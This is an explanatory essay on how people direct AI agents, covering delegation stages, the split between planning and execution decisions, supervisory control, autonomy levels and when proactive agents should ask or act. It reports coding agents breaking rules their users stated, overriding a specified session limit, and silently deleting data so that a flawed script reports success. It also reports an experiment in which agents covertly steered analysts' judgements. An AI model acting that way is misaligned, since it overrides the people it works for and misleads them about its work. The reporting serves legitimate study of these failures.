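# Human roles when AI systems propose and carry out the work

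## From operating machines to directing agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human input, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. People operate most software one action at a time, such as opening a file, typing a figure or pressing send. When they delegate a task to an agent, they give it the authority to carry out the task, with some discretion over how to do it. The agent takes most of the actions, and the person's role shifts towards the start and end of the job.

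Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop asks an agent to deal with customers who are late in paying. His objective is to collect the money without driving anyone away. The agent reads the accounts, finds eleven unpaid invoices and makes a proposal: a friendly reminder for nine customers and a late fee for the two who have owed the longest. Nothing takes effect without the owner's approval, and he strikes out one of the late fees because that customer's husband has just died, which the accounts don't show. During execution, the agent writes and sends the emails, reads the replies and updates the ledger. The owner can follow along and step in, which is supervision. Afterwards comes verification, when he checks whether the work is correct and whether it is what he wanted.

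The remaining stage is accountability. A customer who paid last week but still got a reminder will call the owner. The agent sent the message, but the owner has to explain it and bear the loss if the customer goes elsewhere.

Real jobs are less orderly than this. People skip approval when little is at stake, and many discover their objective only when they see a proposal they dislike. It still helps to distinguish the stages, because each can fail while the others go well. For example, a careful check at the end cannot make up for an objective that was wrong from the start.

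### Two distinctions

Choices within a delegated task are either planning decisions or execution decisions, terms taken from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern how to do it, such as which file to change or which command to run. In the workshop, the owner makes a planning decision when he chooses whether the job ends when the reminders have gone out or only when the money has arrived. The order in which the agent sends the emails is an execution decision.

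The line between them can blur, because whether a choice is a detail depends a good deal on who has to live with it. Anthropic's researchers count the choice of programming language as execution, which is reasonable for a script that someone will run once. A firm that has to maintain the program for ten years, and employs nobody who knows the language, would see it differently. The wording of a reminder to a customer of thirty years is a similar case.

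The other distinction, which everyday talk blurs, is between an agent's autonomy and its initiative. Autonomy is how far a system can work without human input once a task has begun, and initiative is how far it starts or suggests tasks without being asked. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats them as separate dimensions and crosses them to get four arrangements. An ordinary chatbot that answers one question at a time is low on both. A chain of programs that extracts key details from a stack of research papers has high autonomy, because it runs without human input, but low initiative, because someone has to start it. Weiss uses the word "delegation" only for this arrangement, which is narrower than the usual sense. An assistant inside a text editor that comments on each new claim as the writer makes it has low autonomy, because its job is small, but high initiative, because it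 comments unprompted.

Weiss uses the term co-creation for systems that are high on both authority and initiative. The workshop's agent is not there yet, because the owner had to ask. If it noticed the unpaid invoices overnight and drafted the reminders by breakfast, it would be showing initiative, and if it also sent them, it would be high on both. Weiss expects people's ownership of the work to weaken and advises them to reassert their own judgement as the work goes along. Weiss openly bases this advice on the assumption that the user is an expert in the subject and can tell good output from bad. The patterns do not directly apply to novices, and many people who use agents are novices at the task they hand over.

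### Splitting the plan from the work

People divided jobs between those who decide and those who carry out the work long before computers existed. The American engineer Frederick Taylor systematized this division in steelworks and machine shops from the 1880s on. Until then, skilled machinists had mostly worked out for themselves how to cut a piece of metal. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903) says that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and describes how he moved those choices into a planning department, whose clerks wrote an instruction card for each job. The card told the machinist where to start each cut, how deep to make it, how many cuts to take, at what speed, and how long the operation should last. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, staff in one planning room ran a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long. Taylor thought that, in theory, such a works could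 run smoothly for a month without its managers.

Taylor defended the system partly by arguing that it let people do work that had been closed to them. About 95 per cent of the men on Bethlehem's roughing machines, which do the first heavy cutting, had started as labourers. They earned more than labourers but less than skilled machinists. Taylor openly said that this saving on machinists' wages was the attraction, and that the method would reach its full worth only when cheaper men of "smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

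The American writer Harry Braverman treated that frankness as central. In *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*, Braverman (1974) called Taylor's principle the separation of conception from execution. He argued that human work differs from an animal's because the person doing it first forms an idea of the thing to be done. When people work in groups, some can form the idea while others carry it out. Managers wanted this separation because workers who understood the method could set their own pace, and workers who did not understand it cost less. Braverman thought it left workers on the shop floor carrying out their tasks more or less blindly. He refused to call this a split between mental and manual labour, because managers went on to divide office work in the same way.

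The relationship between a person and the agent they direct only partly resembles the one between Taylor's planners and machinists. Taylor's planners decided both what to do and how to do it, down to the depth of the cut, and left the worker no discretion. Someone who delegates to an agent still decides what to do but leaves most of the method to the agent, so the agent now has most of the knowledge of the method. If Braverman was right that control comes with that knowledge, control shifts toward the agent too, and the person who set the objective risks following the work blindly.

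### Goals for people, routine for machines

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) divided work between people and machines differently. In 1957 Licklider, an American psychologist with a strong interest in computers, tried to log what he did during his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. He studied only himself, and he hoped that he was not typical. But he also noticed that he was choosing which problems to attempt by how much clerical work they required, and this was the stronger argument for help from a machine.

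In the partnership he foresaw, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions. People would also handle the rare situations for which the machine had no procedure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later described a problem with this role in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Operators who seldom act lose the practice they need in emergencies.

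Licklider left open how long humans would set the goals. He wrote that people would do so "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of what it does. One of his two main aims was to have computers help frame problems, when a person does not yet know what to ask. The computers of 1960 could not do this because their programmers had to foresee every alternative. When something unforeseen came up, the whole process stopped until a human extended the program.

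### Supervisory control

By the early 1980s, computers were flying aircraft and running power stations for long stretches, and engineers needed an account of what the human operators were now doing. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described their work as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of an expert workshop, bases the term on an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the detailed actions and receives a summary of the results. In the strict sense, supervisory control requires that the computer itself sense the process and act on it, with the human adjusting the computer only from time to time.

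Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into five stages:

1. Plan: settle the goals and decide what the computer should do.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions for the computer (the 1984 report has "instruct").
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or deal with a fault.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

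The stages form loops that run at different speeds. Supervisors make adjustments almost continuously while monitoring. After an intervention, they go back to give new instructions, which takes longer. Lessons feed into the next plan at long intervals. In a nuclear power station of the time, emergency cooling started automatically in an extreme fault, but the operators had to take the follow-up actions and manage lesser failures entirely themselves.

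Most of this carries over to the workshop owner and his invoices. But the cycle has no step at which the human approves a plan, because the human made the plan. Proposal and approval become separate stages only when the machine drafts the plan.

### How much room to give the agent

Sheridan and Hennessy remarked that the more intelligent the staff, the less their supervisor needs to get involved. Engineers have tried to define degrees of human involvement since the 1970s, when Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for driving automation.

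*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. It illustrates them with one hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the agent is asked to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the United States economy since the release of ChatGPT.

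| Level and user's role | Who plans | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user searches, reads and analyses; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, keeps the data analysis, hands over the reading and can take control at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | The user comments on the plan and the findings, and can pause the work or ask for changes, but cannot take over |
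| 4. Approver | The agent | The user sees the plan for information only, supplies passwords and says yes or no to the format the agent has picked for the report |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency stop |

The fixed set-up illustrates the main point, that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unwatched. Developers can therefore keep the lower levels as models become more capable, and Feng and colleagues see good reasons to do so, such as when the work is high-stakes or users want to learn a skill. The change in the user's role from consultant at level 3 to approver at level 4 is subtle but matters a great deal in practice. A level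 3 agent may ask the user what the report should achieve, whereas a level 4 agent asks them to approve details such as the use of bullet points.

Companies have begun to use the scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies by risk the agents an organisation builds for itself, adopts the five roles and sets stricter governance for the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues themselves point out, though, that the gap between levels 4 and 5 can be very thin, because an agent that needs only one click of approval before it can go out and earn money is about as risky as one that needs none. Their proposed test of an agent's level also seems to measure capability, which they wanted to keep separate from level. Testers would let the agent try a set of tasks alone and add human help round by round until it succeeds often enough, and the help it needed would determine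 its level.

The scale also leaves out initiative almost entirely. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so at every level someone has to ask first. Their level 1 agent may offer search terms unprompted, which gives it more initiative than a level 5 agent that works alone for hours on a question a person chose. Describing an agent that finds its own work takes both of Weiss's dimensions, and a level from 1 to 5 records only one.

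### What agents change

In all the earlier arrangements, someone had chosen the method before the machine started. Taylor's clerks wrote it on a card, and Licklider's programmers wrote it into the program. An autopilot responds to every gust, but by rules its engineers chose. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents and reworked Sheridan's five stages into seven. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, they write that older systems largely executed goals or instructions people had specified, whereas a coding agent plans its own approach, explores the existing code, runs commands and changes several files along the way. The person in charge may never have known the method, and in many cases could not have written it down.

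The goal is also less settled than it used to be. This is partly a change of degree, since Sheridan and Hennessy already hoped that computers would suggest courses of action to their operators. But those suggestions were meant to serve a task the operators already had, such as keeping a plant running, whereas an agent with initiative can suggest the task itself. The workshop owner may not have thought of chasing invoices this week until the agent suggested it, and his role is then to judge whether it needs doing.

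The strongest models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the November 2026 measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The work is also varied. At OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, it ranged from monitoring the training of new models, where agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time, to writing the software that serves models to users, where they succeeded 25 per cent of the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A week of work contains far more execution decisions than the person who delegated it could review one by one, so most of that person's influence has to come through the planning decisions, above all the objective.

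## Setting the objective: who decides what and who decides how

People usually tell an agent very little about what they want. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 requests that developers used to open real sessions with coding agents. In 88 per cent of them, the developer stated the problem and little else. Developers explained what a faulty program should do instead, or why they wanted a new feature, in only about 5 per cent. For example, a developer might ask for a fix to a program that crashes when its input is empty. Someone still has to decide whether the program should then show an error message, return an empty result, or skip the record and carry on.

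### Why instructions have gaps

A longer instruction has fewer gaps, but some always remain. A description that covered every case a program might have to handle would be about as long as the program, and its writer would have to think of every case in advance. People also leave out what they take for granted. The workshop owner had no reason to mention a customer's bereavement until he saw her name on the list for a late fee.

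Other gaps exist because the person hasn't decided yet. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who write specifications for coding agents. The interviewees kept refining their goals as the software took shape, and some who had only a vague idea built a rough version first to find out what they wanted.

When an agent's instructions leave a gap, it can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue without noticing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a report, sorts their answers into these categories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to make them public, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of its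 turns. In the other turns, it either had enough information to continue or guessed.

Agents often guess well what a short request leaves out, which is why short requests work at all. When Kim and colleagues rewrote standard test problems to resemble real requests, the agents' success rate fell by only 6.4 percentage points on average. The seven models they tested did not include the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may well guess better.

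An agent's wrong guesses about what a developer wants also tend to be reasonable. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions. They counted only breakdowns the developer objected to, so the figure leaves out wrong guesses that the developer never noticed. The agent had misread what the developer meant in 27 per cent of the breakdowns, and in 44 per cent of those misreadings the developer's instruction had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the reader scrolled, as many websites do.

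### An accountant's script

In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Reconciling accounts means comparing a firm's own record of its payments, the ledger, with its bank statement and explaining every difference.

Suppose she asks the agent for a script that does this each month. The script should pair entries when the amounts are equal and the dates are no more than three days apart, list bank charges separately and report any remaining entries. It must never alter the ledger. She will accept it when it reproduces the reconciliation she did by hand for February. This instruction is unusually detailed compared with those in Kim's sample, but it still leaves a good deal undecided.

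| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Entries match if the amounts are equal and the dates are within three days | The accountant |
| Bank charges go on a separate list | The accountant |
| The script never alters the ledger | The accountant |
| The job is done when the script reproduces February | The accountant |
| The script is in Python and uses a particular library | The agent |
| The leftover entries appear in a spreadsheet, sorted by date | The agent |
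| "Three days" includes weekends and public holidays | The agent, and nobody notices |
| The script reads only the bank entries dated within the month | The agent, and nobody notices |
| Two identical rows in the bank's file are a copying error, so the script deletes one | The agent, and nobody notices |

The accountant will soon discover the rule about the month because she has closed the books many times and knows what a payment in transit looks like. A payment that the firm sends on 31 March may reach the bank on 2 April, so a script that reads only March's statement will report it as missing. Anthropic's accountant also catches a case that the script mishandles at month end.

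The rule about identical rows is more dangerous because it can hide double payments, and catching those is one of the reasons firms reconcile their accounts. The rule is a natural choice, since programmers often remove duplicate rows when they tidy a data file. But if the firm pays a supplier £840 twice by mistake, and the bank's file has no transaction numbers to tell the two payments apart, the script deletes one, matches the other to the ledger and reports that everything agrees. The script passes her test because February had no double payment.

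Choosing how to read the file looked like an execution decision, but it changed what counts as a discrepancy, which is a planning decision. The accountant could have settled it in a second, without knowing any Python, if anyone had asked her.

In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, Leth (2026), a software developer, describes building an app with Claude Code, which proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings didn't sync between devices, so the categories wouldn't either, and the whole design had to change. Asking the question took some experience of apps that sync, but no great knowledge of the programming framework. Leth complains that a plan presents the model's default choices as confidently as the ones it weighed up, so a reader cannot tell which lines were decisions.

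### Who decided what in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic tried to count planning and execution decisions on a large scale, using sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session's transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how, though the agent also made nearly a third of the decisions about what to do.

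The researchers also measured how much work the agent did in response to each user prompt. A typical session had about four exchanges. Each prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and to 2,400 words of output. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users kept more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

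Claude then rated each user's domain expertise in the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating has little to do with rank. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner, and the accountant rates as an expert.

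A novice's prompt sets off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's prompt about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Long chains of actions occur both when an expert gives a precise instruction and when the user leaves the planning to the agent, so the length of the chain alone doesn't show how much the person is in charge.

Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests or code saved to the project's record. In the table below, "trouble" means firm evidence that something went wrong, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. A troubled session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

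| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate software workers from everyone else. This partly addresses the objection that experts choose easier or better-defined tasks. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes.

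Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent, and each of the ten largest occupations came within seven points of the software workers. The gap between the two groups did not change over the seven months. Managers did best, slightly ahead of the software workers. Anthropic suggests that skill in managing people may carry over to agents, but that managers may also be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted, which counts as a sign of success.

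A second set of figures supports the more mundane explanation. Info Data's *L'AI scrive il codice, ma l'esperto decide la direzione* (2026), an Italian report on the study, gives success rates of 39 per cent for novices and 65 per cent for experts, apparently on a looser measure that doesn't require hard evidence of success. In those figures, software workers succeed 60 per cent of the time and managers 55 per cent, so managers no longer lead.

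### How far the evidence supports the split

An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. When a session goes smoothly, the user's directions may look more precise than they were, which would exaggerate the value of expertise. The bias can also understate that value, because correcting the agent makes a user look more expert but also counts as evidence of failure. Requiring a hard sign of success, such as passing tests, helps because the user's tone doesn't affect the result.

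Some outside evidence supports using models to judge success. Two people rated 100 of Baumann's public sessions by hand, and 88 scored at least 50 out of 100. This is close to the 87.5 per cent of the whole collection to which a model gave such scores. This comparison doesn't test ratings of expertise or of who made which decision. Anthropic compared its classifiers with a strong reference model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions, but it thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard.

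The weak point in the claim that people decide what and agents decide how is the list of "meaningful decisions". In the accountant's session, the rule about identical rows would appear only as a line of code. If the model left the rule off the list, the agent's share of the decisions would be underestimated. If the rule was included, the model would probably classify it as execution, because it concerns what code to write. In both cases the accountant would appear to have had more control than she did.

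Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after the session ended, so it doesn't know whether anyone used the code or whether it worked. The accountant's script would count as a verified success. This probably overstates novices' success the most, since they are the least able to see that a result is wrong, so expertise may matter more than the study shows. Baumann and colleagues followed the code a little further and found that only 59 per cent of what agents wrote survived into the versions that developers saved.

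The study covers only interactive sessions. It excludes work in which another program starts the agent and nobody talks to it while it runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. In that work, people make their planning decisions when they set up the system, and the agent handles anything unexpected after that on its own. The 70 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the human share of planning across all the work that agents do.

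Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and customers will like to hear that the tool leaves them in charge and rewards what they know. Because the transcripts are private, outsiders can't reread them or test how the split changes when the line between planning and execution moves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a qualitative study of early adopters, does find a similar division. The developers all settled the purpose, constraints and success criteria before handing work over, and agents could draft specifications but had no authority to decide. Early adopters may be more careful than most, though, and hardly anyone in Kim's sample wrote that much down in an opening request.

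In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable answers. The researchers had secretly instructed each analyst's agent to favour one answer to each question, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence.

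Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report on the trial, says that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and 15 per cent credited them to the AI. Yet 52 per cent of those who answered the closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

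A model reading those transcripts would presumably attribute most of the choices to the analysts, since they had the last word. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* also reports that the trial was limited to a single task and used agents that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. The options were also close in merit, so the analysts lost little by deferring. The agents had less influence on the analysts' final advice, which depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, against 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else.

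The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's summary. When people work with Claude Code in conversation, they state most of the planning decisions. We do not know how many of those decisions they would have reached without the agent, or how many other planning decisions neither side put into words.

### Writing the objective down

People can bring hidden decisions into the open by writing a specification, a document that describes what to build, before the agent starts coding. Colleagues and later agents can also read it, whereas intentions stated only in a chat disappear with the chat. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, almost all from 2025 or 2026.

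Makers of specification tools mostly advise users to state what the software must do and leave out how. But about 78 per cent of the specifications in one sample of popular projects included implementation details. Users added them for tasks they doubted the agent could handle, and to supply knowledge it couldn't infer, such as in-house rules. These details make a specification go out of date sooner, because the names of functions and libraries change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

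Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made the agents' work more reliable, but they couldn't separate that benefit from improvements in the models over the same months. One team that compared specifications with direct prompting reported that specifications used two to three times as many tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for text, and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the code was better.

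Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of a specification comes from writing it, because writing forces people to work out what they want. They propose an experiment with three groups: in the first, the agent receives a specification; in the second, developers write one but the agent never sees it; and in the third, there is no specification. If the first two groups did equally well, working out what to ask for would matter more than giving the agent the document.

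That explanation doesn't fit how people produce specifications. Agents drafted most of them, and most users of the tools read the drafts only in part or asked other agents to review them. An unread specification can include a decision that nobody made. If the accountant's specification had a line on page six about the script removing duplicate rows, she would be no better off unless she read it.

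Agents also depart from the written specification. Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that sets a user's session to expire after 60 minutes when the specified limit is 30. In Tang's data, the most common breakdown, at 38 per cent, was an agent breaking a rule that the developer had stated, so the instructions had no gap for extra wording to fill.

There is plenty of advice on how to write a good specification. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices, and a majority of the 15 practitioners consulted endorsed every one. Their endorsement shows that the advice sounds right to people who do the work, but not whether agents misunderstand less when people follow it.

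There is somewhat better evidence for acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet before the person accepts it. Kim and colleagues added different kinds of information to the same request and measured the effect. Stating the desired behaviour, which is close to an acceptance criterion, raised success on bug fixes by 8 percentage points, and giving a reason for wanting a new feature raised success by up to 7. Steps for reproducing the fault and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agent can find much of that for itself but can't look up what the user wants.

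Agarwal's interviews are consistent with this. Most participants who set acceptance criteria, checked them or reviewed the agent's tests did not describe verification as a problem, though this is only an association. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it may carry the same misunderstanding into all of them. The accountant's February test came from her own work, so the agent's assumptions couldn't affect it, but it covered only what had happened in February. Another criterion, requiring the script to list any payment that appears twice on the statement, would have exposed the fault.

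### Plans and questions

Several coding agents can draft a plan and wait for the user's approval before changing anything. The plan shows how the agent has understood the task while mistakes are still easy to correct. But Leth found that reviewing a plan mostly meant editing details, while its overall shape was set in the first few seconds and stayed the same. Leth now does most of this work before the agent writes anything. A plan also shows only the choices the agent lists, which are unlikely to include a rule for reading a bank file.

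Agents can also ask the user questions while planning. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar describes three attempts to get Claude to ask better questions. The team first attached questions to the finished plan, which confused the model because the user's answers might contradict the plan. Then they asked Claude to write questions in a fixed text format, but it kept adding sentences or dropping options. They settled on a separate tool that shows the user a set of options and halts the agent until the user answers. Claude can call it at any time, but its instructions encourage this mainly in plan mode.

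Whether an agent asks the user for clarification may depend as much on having a tool for asking as on the model. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, one model asked the user about three times as often in OpenAI's coding program, Codex, as in another program, OpenCode. The researchers suspect the difference comes from an explicit "ask the user" tool. They also found that agents that stopped without acting had almost never refused the task, but had either asked a question or failed without telling the user.

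Training can also help an agent judge when a question is worth asking. The agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 86 per cent of the vague instructions in a standard test set, and it was right about whether to ask for 84 per cent of all instructions, vague and complete. Both figures are far above the 3 per cent of turns in which agents asked a question in Baumann's real sessions, but the comparison is loose because many real turns need no question.

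How much agents gain from asking questions depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how agents would perform if they received the information they asked for. The estimated success rate rose by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8 when the background was. When the instruction left out a constraint, agents finished hardly any more tasks but broke fewer rules. This fits Kim's results, in which information about the goal helped most.

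Nearly all of this research assumes that the answers exist. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, the coding agent questions a simulated client who has the complete requirements, and another agent checks each reply before passing it on. Real clients may not understand a question, or may not know the answer until they hear it asked. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, therefore looks at which questions users can answer as well as which missing facts matter, and warns that extra questions can waste people's effort without improving the result.

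The accountant could not say whether the script should remove duplicate rows when it loads the file, because she doesn't know what that involves. If the agent asked her whether two payments of £840 to the same supplier on the same day might both be real, she would say yes, and that she wants to see them. To ask the question that way, the agent has to recognise that removing duplicates could affect her objective, and a tool for asking questions doesn't give it that ability.

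## Systems that anticipate what people will want

The accountant at least knew she wanted a script, whereas a proactive agent infers what a person will want and offers it, or does it, before anyone asks.

GitHub Copilot proposes the next lines of code while a programmer is still typing. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, group it with Google's Gemini as proactive tools, though they complain that people now use "proactive" for anything from a simple reminder to a system that pursues a goal on its user's behalf. OpenClaw, which anyone can install, runs an always-available personal agent on the owner's device. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, imagine such agents preparing the next day's work overnight, but they note that most agents still wait for a request.

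### From watching to acting

A proactive agent observes what a person is doing, infers their goal, and decides whether and when to ask or act. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes one such agent, SpotMe, a browser assistant that helps people explore a public website of statistics on killings by American police. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sends a language model the last 30 seconds of activity: ten screenshots, the user's clicks and a transcript of anything the user said aloud.

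In one example, a user says that 70 per cent of the incidents involved Black people, but the chart on the screen shows 35 per cent. SpotMe infers that he has misread the chart. It then weighs how strong the evidence is, what a correction would add, what would happen if it said nothing, and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. All four favour speaking, so it corrects him. With weaker evidence it would offer help, and with nothing to contribute it would stay silent.

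Users find an agent's silence hard to interpret. Some of the 16 people who tried SpotMe thought it was slow when it stayed silent, until they opened a log of the times it had decided not to speak. Without a log, a user can't tell whether an agent considered a problem and dismissed it or never detected it.

Systems that anticipate what people want must also decide when to offer help. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, an assistant that read each email as the user opened it and estimated whether the user would want the calendar. His team found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer when the message was longer.

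### When to stay silent, ask or act

Horvitz also gave a rule for the final step, which researchers still build on. The agent estimates the probability that the person wants the help, calculates the expected value of each option, and chooses the option with the highest value.

Suppose the workshop's agent notices an overdue invoice and drafts a reminder. Sending it is worth 5 to the owner if he wants it sent. Sending one that he doesn't want costs him 20, because it may offend a customer. Asking him costs 1 whatever he answers, and silence counts as 0. If *p* is the probability that he wants the reminder sent, the options are worth:

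- Silence: 0
- Asking: 5*p* − 1, since he gets the benefit if he says yes but pays for the interruption either way
- Acting: 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 25*p* − 20

Asking is better than staying silent when 5*p* − 1 is above 0, so when the probability *p* is above 20 per cent. Acting is better than asking when 25*p* − 20 is more than 5*p* − 1, so when *p* is above 95 per cent.

| Chance that he wants it | Silence | Ask | Act | Best choice |
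|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.5 | −17.5 | Stay silent |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | −7.5 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 97% | 0 | 3.85 | 4.25 | Act |

If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the owner wants a reminder, sending it without asking would still do more good than harm on average. But over ten such cases, asking each time does 10 units of harm through interruptions, while not asking does 20 through the one unwanted reminder, so the agent should ask.

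In general, the agent should ask when the probability that the owner wants the help exceeds the burden of asking divided by the value of the help (1/5). It should act without asking when that probability exceeds 1 minus the burden of asking divided by the harm of a mistake (1 − 1/20). The value of the help doesn't affect the second threshold because the owner gets it whether or not the agent asks first, so more useful help doesn't justify acting alone with less certainty.

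The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is worse when the person is concentrating on something else, and that silence is worse when the person is in a hurry. If a busy owner minds each question twice as much, the agent should ask only when it is more than 40 per cent sure the owner wants the action, but it should also act without asking above 90 per cent. A designer who counts only the annoyance of questions will therefore build an agent that acts without asking more often when people are busy. If a mistake also does twice as much harm, the upper threshold returns to 95 per cent.

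### How the person drops out

The owner takes part only when the probability lies between the two thresholds, and that range narrows as mistakes become less harmful. If the mail program holds each reminder for an hour so that he can cancel it, and the harm of an unwanted one falls to 4, the agent acts alone when the probability is above 75 per cent. If the harm falls to 1.25, the two thresholds meet at 20 per cent and the agent never asks.

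Better prediction has a similar effect without moving the thresholds. Suppose 100 invoices fall overdue in a year and the owner would want reminders sent for half of them. An agent that has no idea which half will give each invoice a 50 per cent chance of being one he wants a reminder for, and will ask him 100 times. The owner gains 250 from the reminders he approves and loses 100 to interruptions, which leaves 150. A better agent correctly puts 50 invoices at 97 per cent and the other 50 at 3 per cent. It sends reminders for the first 50 and ignores the rest, without asking. The owner ends up with a little over 210, but he no longer decides anything, and one or two reminders go out that he would have stopped.

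This works only if the agent's probabilities match how often it is correct. An agent that is 97 per cent sure but correct 80 per cent of the time gains nothing on average by acting, when it would have gained 3 points by asking.

The owner can still choose the numbers, as in LookOut, which let users enter their own values for each outcome or just set the two thresholds. This is an unusual planning decision because it determines which later decisions the person will see. People would make this choice differently. After trying SpotMe, seven of the 16 participants let it help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent until they spoke to it, and three said it depended on the context.

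Zargham and colleagues write that people usually want a system to take little initiative at first and accept more as they get to know it. Familiarity with the subject may have the opposite effect. Two participants in Khan and colleagues' study wanted SpotMe to help directly while a topic or website was new to them, and to ask first once it was familiar. If that is common, people will give agents the most freedom where they are least able to spot a bad suggestion.

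### How well agents judge what help to give

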